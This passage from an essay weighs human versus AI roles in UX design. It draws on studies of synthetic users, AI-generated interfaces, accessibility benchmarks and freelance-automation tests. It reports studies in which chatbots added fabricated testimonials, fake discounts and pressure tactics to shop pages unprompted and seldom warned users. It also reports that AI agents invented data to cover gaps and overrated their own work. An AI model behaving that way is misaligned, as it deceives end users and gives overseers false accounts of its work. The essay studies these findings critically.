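Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (2026) describes a similar success. The firm had asked 604 technology and design professionals which field best describes the work of learning about people's needs and turning them into recommendations. In February 2026 it asked 120 synthetic respondents from a commercial platform the same question. About 70% of the people and 84% of the synthetic respondents used a term containing "UX" or a similar term. Both sets of answers supported the conclusion that no other name has displaced UX, although the synthetic answers varied much less.

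This was probably an easy case, because people have written for decades about what to call UX work, and a model's training data will include much of that writing. There is much less text about how passengers will react to a rebooking screen that nobody has seen. The comparison was also imperfect, because the platform sometimes reworded the question and conducted the survey as an interview.

One way to limit made-up answers is to base the synthetic user on what customers have actually said. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes a prototype that searches a store of social media posts and other customer comments before each reply. It answers only what the comments support, shows which ones it used and indicates when it has found nothing. Fourteen practitioners in research, design, product management and AI strategy tried it. They found it useful for testing reactions before building anything,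 but still regarded it as an addition to research with real people. Truss, who works at Adobe, did not check the answers against what real users think, so the study does not show that the replies are accurate. The method also leaves out people who never post.

These studies compare AI with users. None of them asked designers to predict the clicks or survey answers, so they can't show that a designer's empathy would have done better. In the one comparable result for people, the specialists Dooskin tested did no better than chance at picking the winners of past A/B tests. The failures of synthetic users are a good reason to test a screen with real passengers, but a weaker reason to trust a designer's feeling about what passengers will do.

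### Being with people

Designers have a stronger case when they say that somebody has to go and meet users, though less of this has been tested than they might think. Software can already interview users, as Anthropic's tool did in tens of thousands of interviews. But Nielsen reported in August 2026 that AI interviewers mostly failed to probe deeply. If a passenger says, "It was fine, my sister sorted it out," an interviewer who moves on to ask how satisfied they were won't learn why the sister did it. A good interviewer would ask, and might find that the passenger can't read the small print on the screen or has no credit card.

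Shallow probing matters less when the questions are fixed and the team wants many answers, for example to learn which of four known problems is most common. It matters most in the discover phase, when the team doesn't yet know what the problems are. The limit doesn't look permanent, because people teach one another to choose follow-up questions by going over transcripts, and experts' examples were enough to teach a small model to write customer needs.

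Passengers might trust either a designer or an AI interviewer more. Some will say more to a person who has visibly made an effort to come and listen. Others may find it easier to tell a machine that they slept on the airport floor because they couldn't afford a hotel. The airline could find out by randomly assigning passengers to a designer or an AI interviewer, then asking analysts to list the needs in each transcript without telling them which kind of interviewer was used. Until someone runs that comparison for a given group of users, designers' claim that they are better at gaining those users' trust is plausible but unproven.

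Noticing what people leave unsaid is partly a matter of reading, and designers are no longer the only ones who can do it. The customers in the wood-stain reviews rarely stated their needs outright, and the fine-tuned model inferred them anyway. But some details, like the toddler in the passenger's arms, never reach a transcript. Software can also capture some of what people do. The airline's app could record every tap and probably read the phone's battery level, and designers would learn more about low batteries from that data than from six interviews at a gate. Somebody would first have to suspect that batteries matter, though, and spending a morning at the gate is a good way to get that idea.

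The choice of whom to ask has even larger effects. Timoshenko and colleagues describe a project for the Product Development and Management Association, which wanted to improve its membership services. The market research firm interviewed 20 current and potential members. The firm learned that long-standing members knew one another and talked in acronyms, which made newcomers feel like outsiders. The association changed its events and how it brings in new members.

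The firm's fine-tuned model analyzed the same transcripts and found every major theme and 80% of the detailed needs in the final list. But it could find the newcomers' discomfort only because someone had decided to interview people outside the association. With only the members' transcripts, even a perfect model would have missed much of the problem.

AI can make such a choice too. A chatbot will readily suggest talking to non-members, because that is standard advice. The hard part for a company is usually acting on it. Blind passengers are harder to recruit than frequent flyers, and people who gave up on the airline years ago are harder still. Someone has to spend money and persuade a manager that the delay is worthwhile. Designers do this work on users' behalf, mostly without their involvement.

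### What a researcher adds

In November 2026 Nielsen Norman Group published *Can AI Generate Good Designs from Raw User Data?*, an experiment on whether AI still needs a person to interpret user research for it. Megan Chan and Rachel Banawa had an AI model design a one-page form for rebooking a cancelled flight (the airline's task) and a multistep checkout for an online shop. Within each task they kept the request and the description of the design system the same and changed only the research that came with it. The model received either about 100 raw user comments or a synthesis of those comments into findings and recommendations. Because AI output varies from one run to the next, they generated eight designs for each task with each kind of research, 32 in total.

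A person and an AI judge scored every design without knowing which condition it came from. Their scorecard was written in advance and included criteria such as whether every checkout step shows the items being bought. The published scores are the person's, and after calibration the two agreed on about 96% of decisions. Designs based on the synthesis met 77.9% of the criteria on average, and designs based on raw comments met 69.5%. This 8.4-point difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) and means that designs based on the synthesis had a little over a quarter fewer failures.

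Part of the rebooking form's 11.4-point gain came from how it handled loyalty miles, which a few of the comments had complained about. All eight forms made from the synthesis told passengers whether the cancellation would affect their miles, while none of the eight made from raw comments did. In the checkout task, several people had complained that items vanished from the cart. Nearly all of the designs made from the synthesis kept the items and the total visible at every step, compared with fewer than half of those made from raw comments. The checkout still gained only 5.5 points overall. Chan and Banawa suggest that the request already contained some of the answers, because it mentioned a new customer with a discount code and two days to get a gift.

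The miles show why raw comments can be a poor brief. A model that goes straight from 100 comments to a screen has to select which complaints get space while it also arranges fields and buttons, and it can easily drop one that only a few people made. But a rare complaint can matter a great deal to the people who make it, and frequent flyers, who collect the most miles, are customers an airline needs to keep happy.

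The comparison doesn't show that human understanding produced the 8.4-point gain. The researcher had analysed the comments with an AI tool, then made the final decisions about which findings to include and what to recommend. Unlike the raw comments, the synthesis had been through an extra round of analysis, contained instructions about what to build, and included only what a person had chosen. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. Chan and Banawa note that the full study was more complicated than the two conditions they compare, but neither of those conditions isolates the researcher's contribution, which would require a synthesis made by AI alone.

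Such a synthesis could plausibly recover a good part of the gain. A model that has to list findings before it designs anything considers the comments about miles before it has to think about the design. A fine-tuned model like Timoshenko and colleagues' would probably extract a need such as knowing what happens to one's miles. But it might then fail to prioritize that need, because it can't rank needs by importance, and ranking them by frequency would put the miles near the bottom. Klein's account of tools that miss patterns also suggests that the researcher's decisions contributed something. The experiment doesn't show whether the human contribution was large or small.

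The scorecard may also have favored designs based on the recommendations. If its criteria reflect the same reading of the comments as the recommendations do, the model was partly told to do what the graders would check. Even a perfect score would not show that passengers can rebook quickly on the form, because the graders compared the designs with a list and didn't watch anyone use them. But Nielsen Norman Group thinks its figure may understate the benefit of synthesis in more complex situations. That seems reasonable for a company whose complaints arrive in five languages and contradict one another, though such material is harder for the researcher too.

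However much of the benefit depends on the designer, a designer who has 100 comments and an AI tool should write down the findings and recommendations before asking for a screen, and should read the comments that only two or three people made. To measure the designer's contribution, a design team could have the AI write a second set of findings and recommendations without help, generate eight more forms from those, and ask passengers to rebook on all the forms.

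## Who answers for the ethical choices?

A good synthesis of complaints can show the airline that passengers want to know about refunds, but it doesn't settle whether the refund button should be as prominent as the voucher button, which saves the airline money. Designers often have decisions like this in mind when they say that ethical choices must stay human. The decision has four parts. Somebody has to notice that a faint refund button could cost passengers money, and weigh that harm against the airline's savings. Somebody has to be able to refuse to release the screen, and somebody has to answer to the passengers who took a voucher they didn't want.

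Noticing and weighing ethical problems are abilities, so researchers can test whether software has them. Refusing takes power inside a company, and answering for a choice means owing other people an explanation and a remedy. A model or a designer could be good at noticing and weighing without being in a position to refuse or answer.

### Deceptive patterns nobody asked for

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, tested whether ChatGPT adds deceptive patterns when people simply ask for better sales. They recruited 20 people who knew some web programming and gave them a fictional shoe shop. Half had ChatGPT build a product page, then asked it twice to make customers more likely to buy the shop's own sneaker. The other half had it build a checkout page, then asked twice for more newsletter sign-ups. To leave the choice of method to ChatGPT, they discarded any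 session in which the participant named a design element, said how to change it or used a word like "force".

Six of the 20 first versions contained a deceptive pattern. After two rounds of requests, all 20 did, with an average of five each and a maximum of nine. The final pages included 18 discounts, 11 sets of testimonials, 11 limited-time messages and seven low-stock warnings, all of which ChatGPT had made up.

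Some of these are deceptive only if the shop doesn't make them true. A discount is honest if customers really get it. The count also included listing the shop's own shoe first, which most people would accept. Invented testimonials are harder to defend, though one could treat them as placeholder text if ChatGPT had clearly said they were, which it almost never did. In one chat it suggested swapping in real customer feedback "if available". In another it advised care with a pre-ticked newsletter box "to avoid negative reactions", which sounds like concern for the shop rather than its customers. Sixteen of the 20 chats contained no caution.

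Krauß and colleagues reran the prompts from five sessions on two other models. Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly used fewer patterns than ChatGPT, partly because it didn't always make the changes it proposed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about as many as ChatGPT or somewhat fewer, and in one session its output described its tactics as aggressive and advised the user to consider the law and ethics.

ChatGPT could explain how the patterns work and recognise deception when a request used the word, but it didn't raise the subject when the request was about sales. It told participants that its changes relied on "psychological triggers" such as urgency and scarcity. When the researchers later asked it to invent new kinds of deceptive design, it displayed a warning and then supplied eight.

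In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2025 build 15 components of an online shop, such as a shopping cart and a screen for cancelling a membership. Four people with backgrounds in interaction design examined the results. When the models had no instruction about whose interests to serve, 52.5% of the components contained at least one deceptive pattern. This rose to 68.3% when the models were told to maximise sales, time on the site and similar measures. It was 46.7% when they were told to follow usability principles, such as clear feedback, but the drop from 52.5% was small enough to be chance.

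How often the models produced deceptive patterns depended heavily on what they were building. All 72 banners advertising deals contained one, as did 82% of the membership cancellation screens, but only 7% of the order-tracking screens and 6% of the search panels did. The patterns appeared mostly where the interests of the shop and the customer conflict. An airline's choice between refund and voucher involves the same kind of conflict.

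These percentages also rest on a broad definition. The most common pattern was colour used to urge people on, which Chen and colleagues identified partly from the models' own explanations. A red button could count because the model's explanation linked red to urgency, though many designers would call that ordinary marketing. Other results are harder to dismiss. Some cancellation screens let customers pause their membership but not cancel it, and about two-thirds of the membership forms that collected personal details had no explanation of how the shop would use those details. A reviewer could easily miss that omission, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

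### Can instructions do the weighing?

If the default is poor, a team can try to write its ethics into the request. Chen and colleagues tested this with two of the models and six of the components, which gave 72 components for each instruction:

| Instruction added to the request | Components with a deceptive pattern |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Follow usability principles | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns | 48.6% |
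| Avoid six kinds of deception, each described | 45.8% |
| Follow twelve human values, such as privacy, informed consent and autonomy | 38.9% |

The values worked best, perhaps because they gave the models something to do instead of something to avoid. For example, a model that was told to ensure informed consent labelled a product's button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now". But the differences in the table aren't statistically reliable, and they come almost entirely from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 22 deceptive components out of 36 without extra instructions and 11 with the twelve values. DeepSeek-V3 made 17 in both conditions.

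Asking a model to clean up afterwards isn't reliable either. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, when GPT-4o was told to make a page less manipulative, it removed the code behind possible deceptive patterns in 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones.

Whoever writes an instruction for a model also takes on the ethical weighing. A person who tells it to maximise sales has already decided much about the refund button, probably without thinking of it. An instruction to "support users' autonomy" is also a decision, but it leaves the model to interpret what autonomy means on a screen with a refund and a voucher.

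The developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current tools, and newer models may well warn more often. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* set out a plan in June 2026 to test the design and coding tools Cursor, v0 and Framer AI on 600 designs, using requests that range from neutral to openly manipulative, but there are no results yet. A team can check its own tool in an hour by asking for a cancellation screen ten times and looking for the option to cancel in each one.

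### Accessibility faults

Hardly any company profits from an accessibility fault, such as a button that a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud to blind users) can't identify. These faults are therefore a test of how well models notice a harm when there is little to weigh against it.

ServiceNow, a software company, and the GAAD Foundation, which promotes digital accessibility, run a test called AIMAC to see whether AI models build accessible pages without being told to. McErlean and Devon explain in *AIMAC* that 37 models are prompted to build pages in 28 categories, with no mention of accessibility, and a standard checking program then counts the faults. In AIMAC's *Government* results, the average page had 9.4 faults, and two of the 37 models produced a page with none. Real government home pages averaged 37.2 in a separate scan with a different checker. The generated pages were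 probably simpler and the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that AI builds less accessible pages than the people who built existing sites.

Choosing a more powerful model doesn't reliably help. In AIMAC's *Technology and Computing* results, where a lower fault score is better, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18.2 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.5. GPT-5.2 Pro led overall with 2.8. All three models are from 2025.

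The most common fault was too little contrast between text and background. A checker that runs on every page can catch this without any ethical judgment from the model. Reminding the model to make pages accessible is less effective. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) cites research in which AI-written interfaces still had barriers even when the request asked for accessibility, and a study of 88 websites in which AI could fix only about 70% of the faults. Checkers can detect that a button has a label, but not that the label "Option 2" means nothing to a passenger who can't see option 1.

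Some accessibility specialists think AI has already made the web less accessible. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, scans a million home pages every year. Its *tolerating inaccessibility* reports that the average number of detected errors rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* quotes WebAIM's suspicion of "automated or AI-assisted coding practices", along with third-party code, but the scan can't identify who or what wrote a page. According to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026), the number of elements on the average page grew by 22.5% in the same year, so errors per element fell by about a tenth, though that doesn't help someone who has to get through the whole page with a keyboard. If AI contributed to the rise in errors, it may have done so by making big pages easier to build.

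### Who can refuse

Noticing a harm only helps if somebody can act on it. Cha and colleagues' workshops with UX practitioners suggest who can say no to AI in a company. Compliance departments can, and they can take so long that one researcher sometimes got approval in week seven of an eight-week project. Clients in finance and consulting can too, and some banned AI outright. Privacy law also slowed adoption at a healthcare company.

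The designers mostly could not decide for themselves whether to use AI. They tried tools informally and gave feedback, but managers made the decision, usually on grounds of efficiency and business value. One senior product designer said the business wanted him to generate interfaces with AI even though the output was "currently trash". One consultant, who had to push colleagues with ethical objections to use AI, seems to have treated their objections as reluctance to overcome, much like a lack of training. Another designer asked whether her team might lose the option not to use AI for particular tasks.

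These people were refusing to use a tool, not refusing to ship a harmful screen, and a designer who must use Figma's agent may still be free to reject what it makes. But earlier research suggests this freedom is limited too. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which designers recognised deceptive patterns but lacked the influence to stop them. Krauß and colleagues cite interviews in which designers who had ignored possible harms blamed inflexible clients, or a duty to their employer to "do as they're told".

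Content designers have somewhat more leverage because, as one UX designer in the workshops explained, they work closely with the legal team. A legal objection usually stops a release faster than an ethical one. A company that replaces its content designer with a text generator may get good copy but lose the person who would have asked the lawyers about the refund link.

Answering for the work is also harder when people pass on AI output without checking it. Workshop participants described colleagues who did this, including with strategy documents that contained made-up links. Several wanted a habit of disclosing AI use, similar to Wikipedia's rule about citing sources. Without one, a designer may approve a screen believing that a colleague thought about the refund button, when nobody did.

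### What the law asks of a person

The law asks for a human being in some places and not in others, and its reasons differ.

Copyright law requires a human author, at least in the United States, where a federal appeals court upheld the requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter in March 2025. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing a prompt doesn't by itself make someone the author of the result, although people can claim copyright in what they select, arrange or change. This gives companies a commercial reason to keep people involved, but the rule covers ownership, not ethical responsibility. A company may release a screen that no person drew, though it may struggle to stop competitors from copying it. A deceptive screen drawn by hand gets the same copyright protection as any other.

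Architecture comes much closer to what designers mean when they say a person must decide. US states license architects, who put a seal on their drawings and can lose their licence. The model rules of the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards, which states adapt, generally let architects seal only drawings that they prepared or that others prepared under their "responsible control". Responsible control means controlling the content, and having detailed professional knowledge of it, while the drawings are being made. Reviewing and correcting other people's drawings afterwards doesn't count.

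That rule is stricter than most designers' idea of keeping the final decision. It was written with human drafters in mind, so it doesn't settle whether a generative tool is one of the "others" or just a drafting tool. If it is one of the others, an architect who asks for forty floor plans and seals the best one hasn't exercised responsible control, however carefully they checked it, while one who sets the constraints and follows the reasoning through each revision probably has.

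Accessibility law holds the provider of a service responsible, whoever designed it. The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 and covers online shops and airlines' websites and apps. The provider has to meet the requirements and explain how it does so. If an inaccessible screen stops a blind passenger from rebooking, the airline is in breach whether a designer, an AI agent or a contractor made the screen. The Act doesn't require any particular person to have approved it.

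Deceptive patterns can be illegal. Chen and colleagues list the EU's Digital Services Act, which forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces, and a Californian privacy law that bars the use of deceptive patterns to obtain consent. Krauß and colleagues judged that some of their participants' pages would have broken European law, especially those with fake reviews. UX designers don't need a licence to practise, so in most cases the company bears the legal consequences.

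### Why a person should answer even if AI judges well

The argument that a misled passenger is owed an answer would hold even if a model's screens misled fewer passengers than the designers' screens did. Some passengers would still lose money, and their complaints would be about their own cases, not the average. The model could explain the screen to them, but it can't pay compensation, lose a licence or appear in court, so unless someone else answers for the screen, nobody does.

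The airline itself can do most of this, but a company acts only through people, so there is reason to make a particular person responsible as well. A fine comes after the harm, whereas someone whose job is to check the refund button can stop the release. Without such a person, everyone involved can blame someone else. The designer can blame the tool, the manager can blame the designer, and the tool's developer can cite its terms of use. OpenAI could have done this in the shoe-shop study, because its policies prohibit the fake reviews that ChatGPT wrote. The person responsible needs the authority to say no but doesn't have to be a designer, and a product manager or a lawyer might do the job better.

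Accepting responsibility also isn't enough to make people careful. In the shoe-shop study, 17 of the 20 participants said the person who prompted ChatGPT should answer for the website's effects. Seventeen were also satisfied with their page, and only four criticised it on clear moral grounds, such as the fake reviews. Participants might have looked harder at a real shop with real customers, but people at work are often in a hurry too.

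Keeping a human in charge doesn't guarantee an honest interface, since designers were building deceptive patterns long before they had AI. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) found such patterns on at least 11% of the 11,000 shopping websites it crawled. Some came from outside suppliers, one of which advertised its fake-order feature under the heading "Fake it till you make it". AI models presumably learned some of their deceptive patterns from these sites.

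The objection defeats any claim that people are naturally the ethical part of the process. It may even favour AI in some companies, since a model with well-written instructions could make fewer deceptive screens than a designer with a sales target. We can't tell from the existing figures, because the 2019 crawl searched only the text of whole websites and couldn't have caught a manipulative colour, while Chen and colleagues counted such colours in single components.

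The case for responsibility still holds despite this objection. When a shop installed a fake-order tool, someone had looked for it and chosen it. A shop owner who asks a chatbot for more newsletter sign-ups may end up with a pre-ticked box without deciding to trick anyone. Because it is no longer obvious who is responsible for the decision, it is more important to give someone the job of checking for such tricks.

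The other objection is harder to answer. If a designer would be overruled or sidelined for rejecting a screen, their sign-off shows only whom the company will blame. The workshops suggest that many designers have less power to reject work than their talk of final decisions implies. Designers also need time and knowledge to answer for their choices. The advertising designers in Japan had little time, and Shukla and colleagues warn that people who mainly supervise automation can lose the skill that supervising requires.

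The rules for architects address this objection by tying the signature to control and knowledge. The EU's AI Act sets a similar standard for the systems it classes as high-risk, which don't normally include interface design. The people overseeing such a system must have competence, training and authority, and must be able to override it. An airline could adopt the same standard without waiting for a law. If the designer can't block the release, the person who can, perhaps the manager who set the target for voucher use, should sign instead, with the designer's objections attached.

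That would keep the responsibility human but take part of it away from designers, which would be fairer to them, though some might not welcome it. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular designer really holds the final decision can ask how many screens they have rejected in the past year and how many of those the company released anyway.

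## Has the line moved as the tools improved?

Somebody should be accountable to a passenger who loses money, however good the software gets. But most of designers' other reasons for making a decision themselves depend on what AI can do, and that has changed a great deal since Li and colleagues interviewed 20 UX designers in 2023. Those designers described what AI could and couldn't take over, the faults they saw in the tools, and the features they wanted next. All of this can be checked against the tools of late 2026.

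### The 2023 lists, item by item

| What designers said in 2023 | Late 2026 | Has the line moved? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make rough prototypes, layout variations and versions for different devices | Tools make clickable versions of all of these | Yes, as expected |
| AI designs single screens, and designers want flows across several pages | Google's Stitch generates the next screen when someone clicks a button | Yes |
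| Designers hand work to engineers by hand and want it to go straight into code | Claude Design and Figma connect the design to working code | Yes |
| AI sorts research notes by keyword only | A model trained for the job writes customer needs at least as well as analysts | Yes, for text |
| AI misses fine visual detail | Much better, but still uneven | Partly |
| Originality is human | Clients would accept some AI logos and advertisements, which doesn't show that they are original | Unclear |
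| People must check what AI produces | AI critics improve the work but overrate it | Partly |
| Dealing with managers, clients and engineers is human | The main tests leave this work out | Mostly untested |

The line between human and AI work has moved furthest on chores that designers were glad to lose. In 2023, one designer was still documenting designs by taking screenshots and explaining them to the developers in person. Another wanted Figma prototypes to feed directly into the developers' code. Current tools provide most of what both designers asked for.

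Another complaint from 2023, that AI may not improve the workflow, lasted longer. One designer who watched a demonstration of AI making a mobile screen doubted that it helped at all, because the person had to switch between several tools, redraw icons and regenerate images at a higher resolution. All 20 designers thought AI output needed so much review that it might not save time.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, found some support for this. They recorded 48 experienced freelancers at work on 16 computer tasks, including designing a company's landing page and a project logo, and had four AI agent systems do the same tasks. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to cover gaps. Among the freelancers who used AI themselves, those who fitted it into their usual way of working were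 24.3% faster, while those who let it do the work were 17.7% slower, mostly because they had to check and debug the result.

These averages cover all the tasks, not just design, and the models behind the agents, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Better output needs less debugging, so the 17.7% has probably shrunk or reversed for many tasks. The agents also wrote code for nearly everything, even the visual tasks that people did by eye. That fits the objection of the designer who watched the demonstration and said that designs come from many trials on a sketchpad, not from text prompts. A tool that goes straight from a request to a finished screen may be quick but skip the stage where some designers do their thinking.

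Better tools have affected dealing with other people less than anything else on the list. It could already take more than half of a designer's time in 2023, and it may now take up an even larger share. If a designer spends 20 hours a week in meetings and 20 hours designing, and AI halves the design time, meetings grow from half of a 40-hour week to two-thirds of a 30-hour week without getting any longer. That designer could sincerely report that the job has become more about people, even if AI is no worse at dealing with people than before.

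### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

Testing whether AI has caught up on visual detail and overall quality requires comparing finished AI work with finished human work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) does this with 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, and the fields include graphic design, product design, architecture, 3D modelling, video and game development. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

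An AI agent receives the client's brief and the files the freelancer worked from, and must deliver the finished work. Three trained evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version from the point of view of a reasonable client. The agent succeeds if a majority decide that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that the client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of successes.

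| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

The July figure comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that built the benchmark. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Thirteen months earlier, AI could replace the freelancer on about one project in 40, and the best model can now do so on two in five.

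Better models account for only part of the increase. In 2025 the agents could spend at most $30 per project and spent $2.34 on average. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. With the same resources, the 2025 models would probably have scored somewhat higher. But the models tested in July had similar set-ups and still scored from 6.3% to 15.8%, so the model matters a lot.

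The automation rate covers all fields together, so there is no separate score for interface design, and a field such as audio may be pulling the total up or down. Examples published in July show how far the visual work had come. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model with realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. In an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the newer models produced smoother movements that matched the voice-over better. None of Fable 5's three published examples would have passed as finished work. This is a fair description of visual detail in mid-2026, but the best automation rate has more than doubled since then.

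The early successes are harder to reconcile with the 2023 lists, because designers expected AI to take the routine work first and the creative work last, if ever. In October 2025 the few projects that AI did as well as people were mostly creative ones, such as sound effects for a retro video game, logos and advertisements. Meanwhile, agents made mistakes a careful beginner would avoid, delivering corrupt files, an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one to the next.

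That doesn't settle whether AI is original. The evaluators had to decide only whether its work met the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and a reasonable client may accept a logo that looks like many others. But if "creative work" means the logos and advertisements that clients buy, AI was already doing some of it acceptably when it still couldn't reliably produce files that opened.

### Who judged the work

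Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist. They gave this up because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They asked evaluators for an overall judgment instead, and agreement was 94.4%.

Evaluators agree easily when nearly all the work is bad. When they had to say which of two AI versions was better, or call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their agreement beyond chance was about 0.36, close to that of the designers who rated web pages in AUV-Bench. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on the main question to fall as AI improved, since there would be fewer glaring faults. With the score now at 41.3%, up from 2.5%, many more projects must be close calls, and the score will depend more on the evaluators' taste.

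The evaluators also knew which version was the freelancer's, because it served as the standard. This may have made them harsher on the AI, though they were trained to forgive small faults and omissions in its work if the freelancer's had similar ones.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace these people with an AI judge, an agent that opened both versions and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. They set its strictness so that it matched the human evaluators on earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of the time. Then they gave it work by two models it hadn't seen:

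| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but rated the new ones two to three times as good as they were. One bathroom redesign shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been rendered from was misshapen and had no surface textures. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have seen this immediately, but the AI judge was poor at operating the professional software, so it was likely to miss such flaws.

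A human reviewer who approves designs from thumbnails could make the same mistake, and as the pictures get better, the reviewer can judge less from a glance.

The same update also reports a success for AI judgment. The Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and sent it back until the work met its standard or the budget ran out. This improved the results, partly because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it. So by July 2026, AI criticism was good enough to improve a design but not to judge whether it was finished. The 2023 designers had counted checking AI's output as human work without distinguishing between these two jobs, and AI now does at least part of the first.

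### What the client had already decided

A high automation rate would be weaker evidence about the rest of the designer's job, because each project starts after somebody has decided what to make. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and they told the agents not to ask questions. Suppose the airline had hired a freelancer to draw a screen with one replacement flight and a phone number. An agent could pass by drawing it as well as the freelancer did, and neither would have to find out that families were ending up on separate planes.

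Some freelancers would have asked questions about the brief, as good designers often do. The benchmark can't credit a person or an AI for this, because the only available standard is the work the client accepted. It may therefore understate what people contribute, and also what AI contributes, since AI can ask useful questions when it is allowed to.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make the general version of this argument. They reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones for the research group Epoch AI and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession, though they expected higher scores to go with greater usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for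 its employees, including Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on this benchmark. These weren't design tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about screen design. But it shows that a model can match the freelancer on two commissioned projects in five and still disappoint an employer whose work involves more than following a brief.

### Designers choosing between AI systems

Two other tests rely on professionals' choices. Neither includes human work, so they can show which AI systems professionals prefer but not how close the best one comes to human work.

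For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) had ten tools each build 30 websites and web apps in August 2025. They showed pairs of the results to 194 people who work on digital products, about two-thirds of them designers, and asked which project they would be more likely to deliver to a client. The judges didn't know which tool had made which version. Over 4,075 comparisons, Orchids won most often (67.5% of the time) and Replit least often (38.9%). Figma Make came second, even though it accepted only a 500-character summary of each brief.

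Several of the ten tools probably used the same underlying models, yet their designs were very different. The weaker ones fell back on templates, with the same card grids and generic blue buttons on site after site. The better ones planned the layout and chose pictures and typefaces that belonged together. Jung and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the templates, images and instructions that each company built around the model. If so, the judges were partly rewarding the taste of the people who made the tool. A designer in 2023 had feared that businesses using the same AI tools would end up with similar designs, and in August 2025 this was true of the weaker tools.

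Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, tested something closer to a full commission. Each of their 228 tasks, drawn from 19 fields of design, requires between 6 and 24 matching pieces, such as product pictures, a specification and a slide deck. Large sets are hard for AI because the model loses track of its earlier decisions. Their system, Design Anything, therefore keeps a written record, outside the model, of every piece the client wants, every fact the pieces must agree with and every design decision so far. Once the system has picked a concept, it feeds that image into the later pieces instead of describing it again. A separate program checks for missing pieces and has the model make them.

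With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, Design Anything correctly applied 92.5% of the facts in the brief, such as names and dimensions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, correctly applied 78.1% with the same model. A fact counted only if it was right in every piece that needed it, so a name misspelled on one of three posters did not count.

Professional designers compared complete sets for the same brief, without knowing which system had made them, and chose the one they would give to the client. Ren and colleagues turned these choices into a preference score for each system. An AI judge separately scored how the pieces looked. The published scores include a penalty for missing pieces, and the table shows them with that penalty removed:

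| System and model | Pieces delivered | AI score for looks, out of 100 | Designers' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Anything, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.3% | 91.0 | 74.0% |
| Design Anything, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.6% | 90.2 | 60.7% |
| JarvisHub, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.6% | 91.6 | 49.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 89.6 | 44.4% |
| OpenDesign, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95.2% | 86.4 | 21.8% |

JarvisHub left out about one piece in eight and was the least faithful to the facts, yet designers liked its sets more than twice as much as OpenDesign's. They seem to have cared more about the quality of the pieces than about whether the set was complete. A real client might mind a missing slide deck more. Still, apart from JarvisHub's top mark, the AI's scores for looks follow the designers' choices fairly well, so on this evidence AI judgment and professional taste are similar when the differences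 between systems are large.

In 2023, one designer said that AI could handle basic and repetitive work but not service design, which demands "more systematic and abstract thinking". The test involved a modest example of such thinking, keeping 24 pieces consistent with one idea. Most of the improvement came from a list and a program that checks it, with no change to the model. People keep large projects coherent in much the same way, with style guides and project managers. The brief still came from outside, though, and Design Anything can pause for answers to open questions, so a team could have a person choose the concept and let the software apply it to the rest of the set.

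### Use has changed faster than the way designers talk

In 2023 all 20 designers described AI tools as helpers or assistants, and recommended the words "augmentation" and "enhancement" for what the tools do. In early 2026 most of the designers in the survey that Nielsen summarised still called AI an assistant, although by then nearly all the designers in Designer Fund's survey were using it for design tasks every week.

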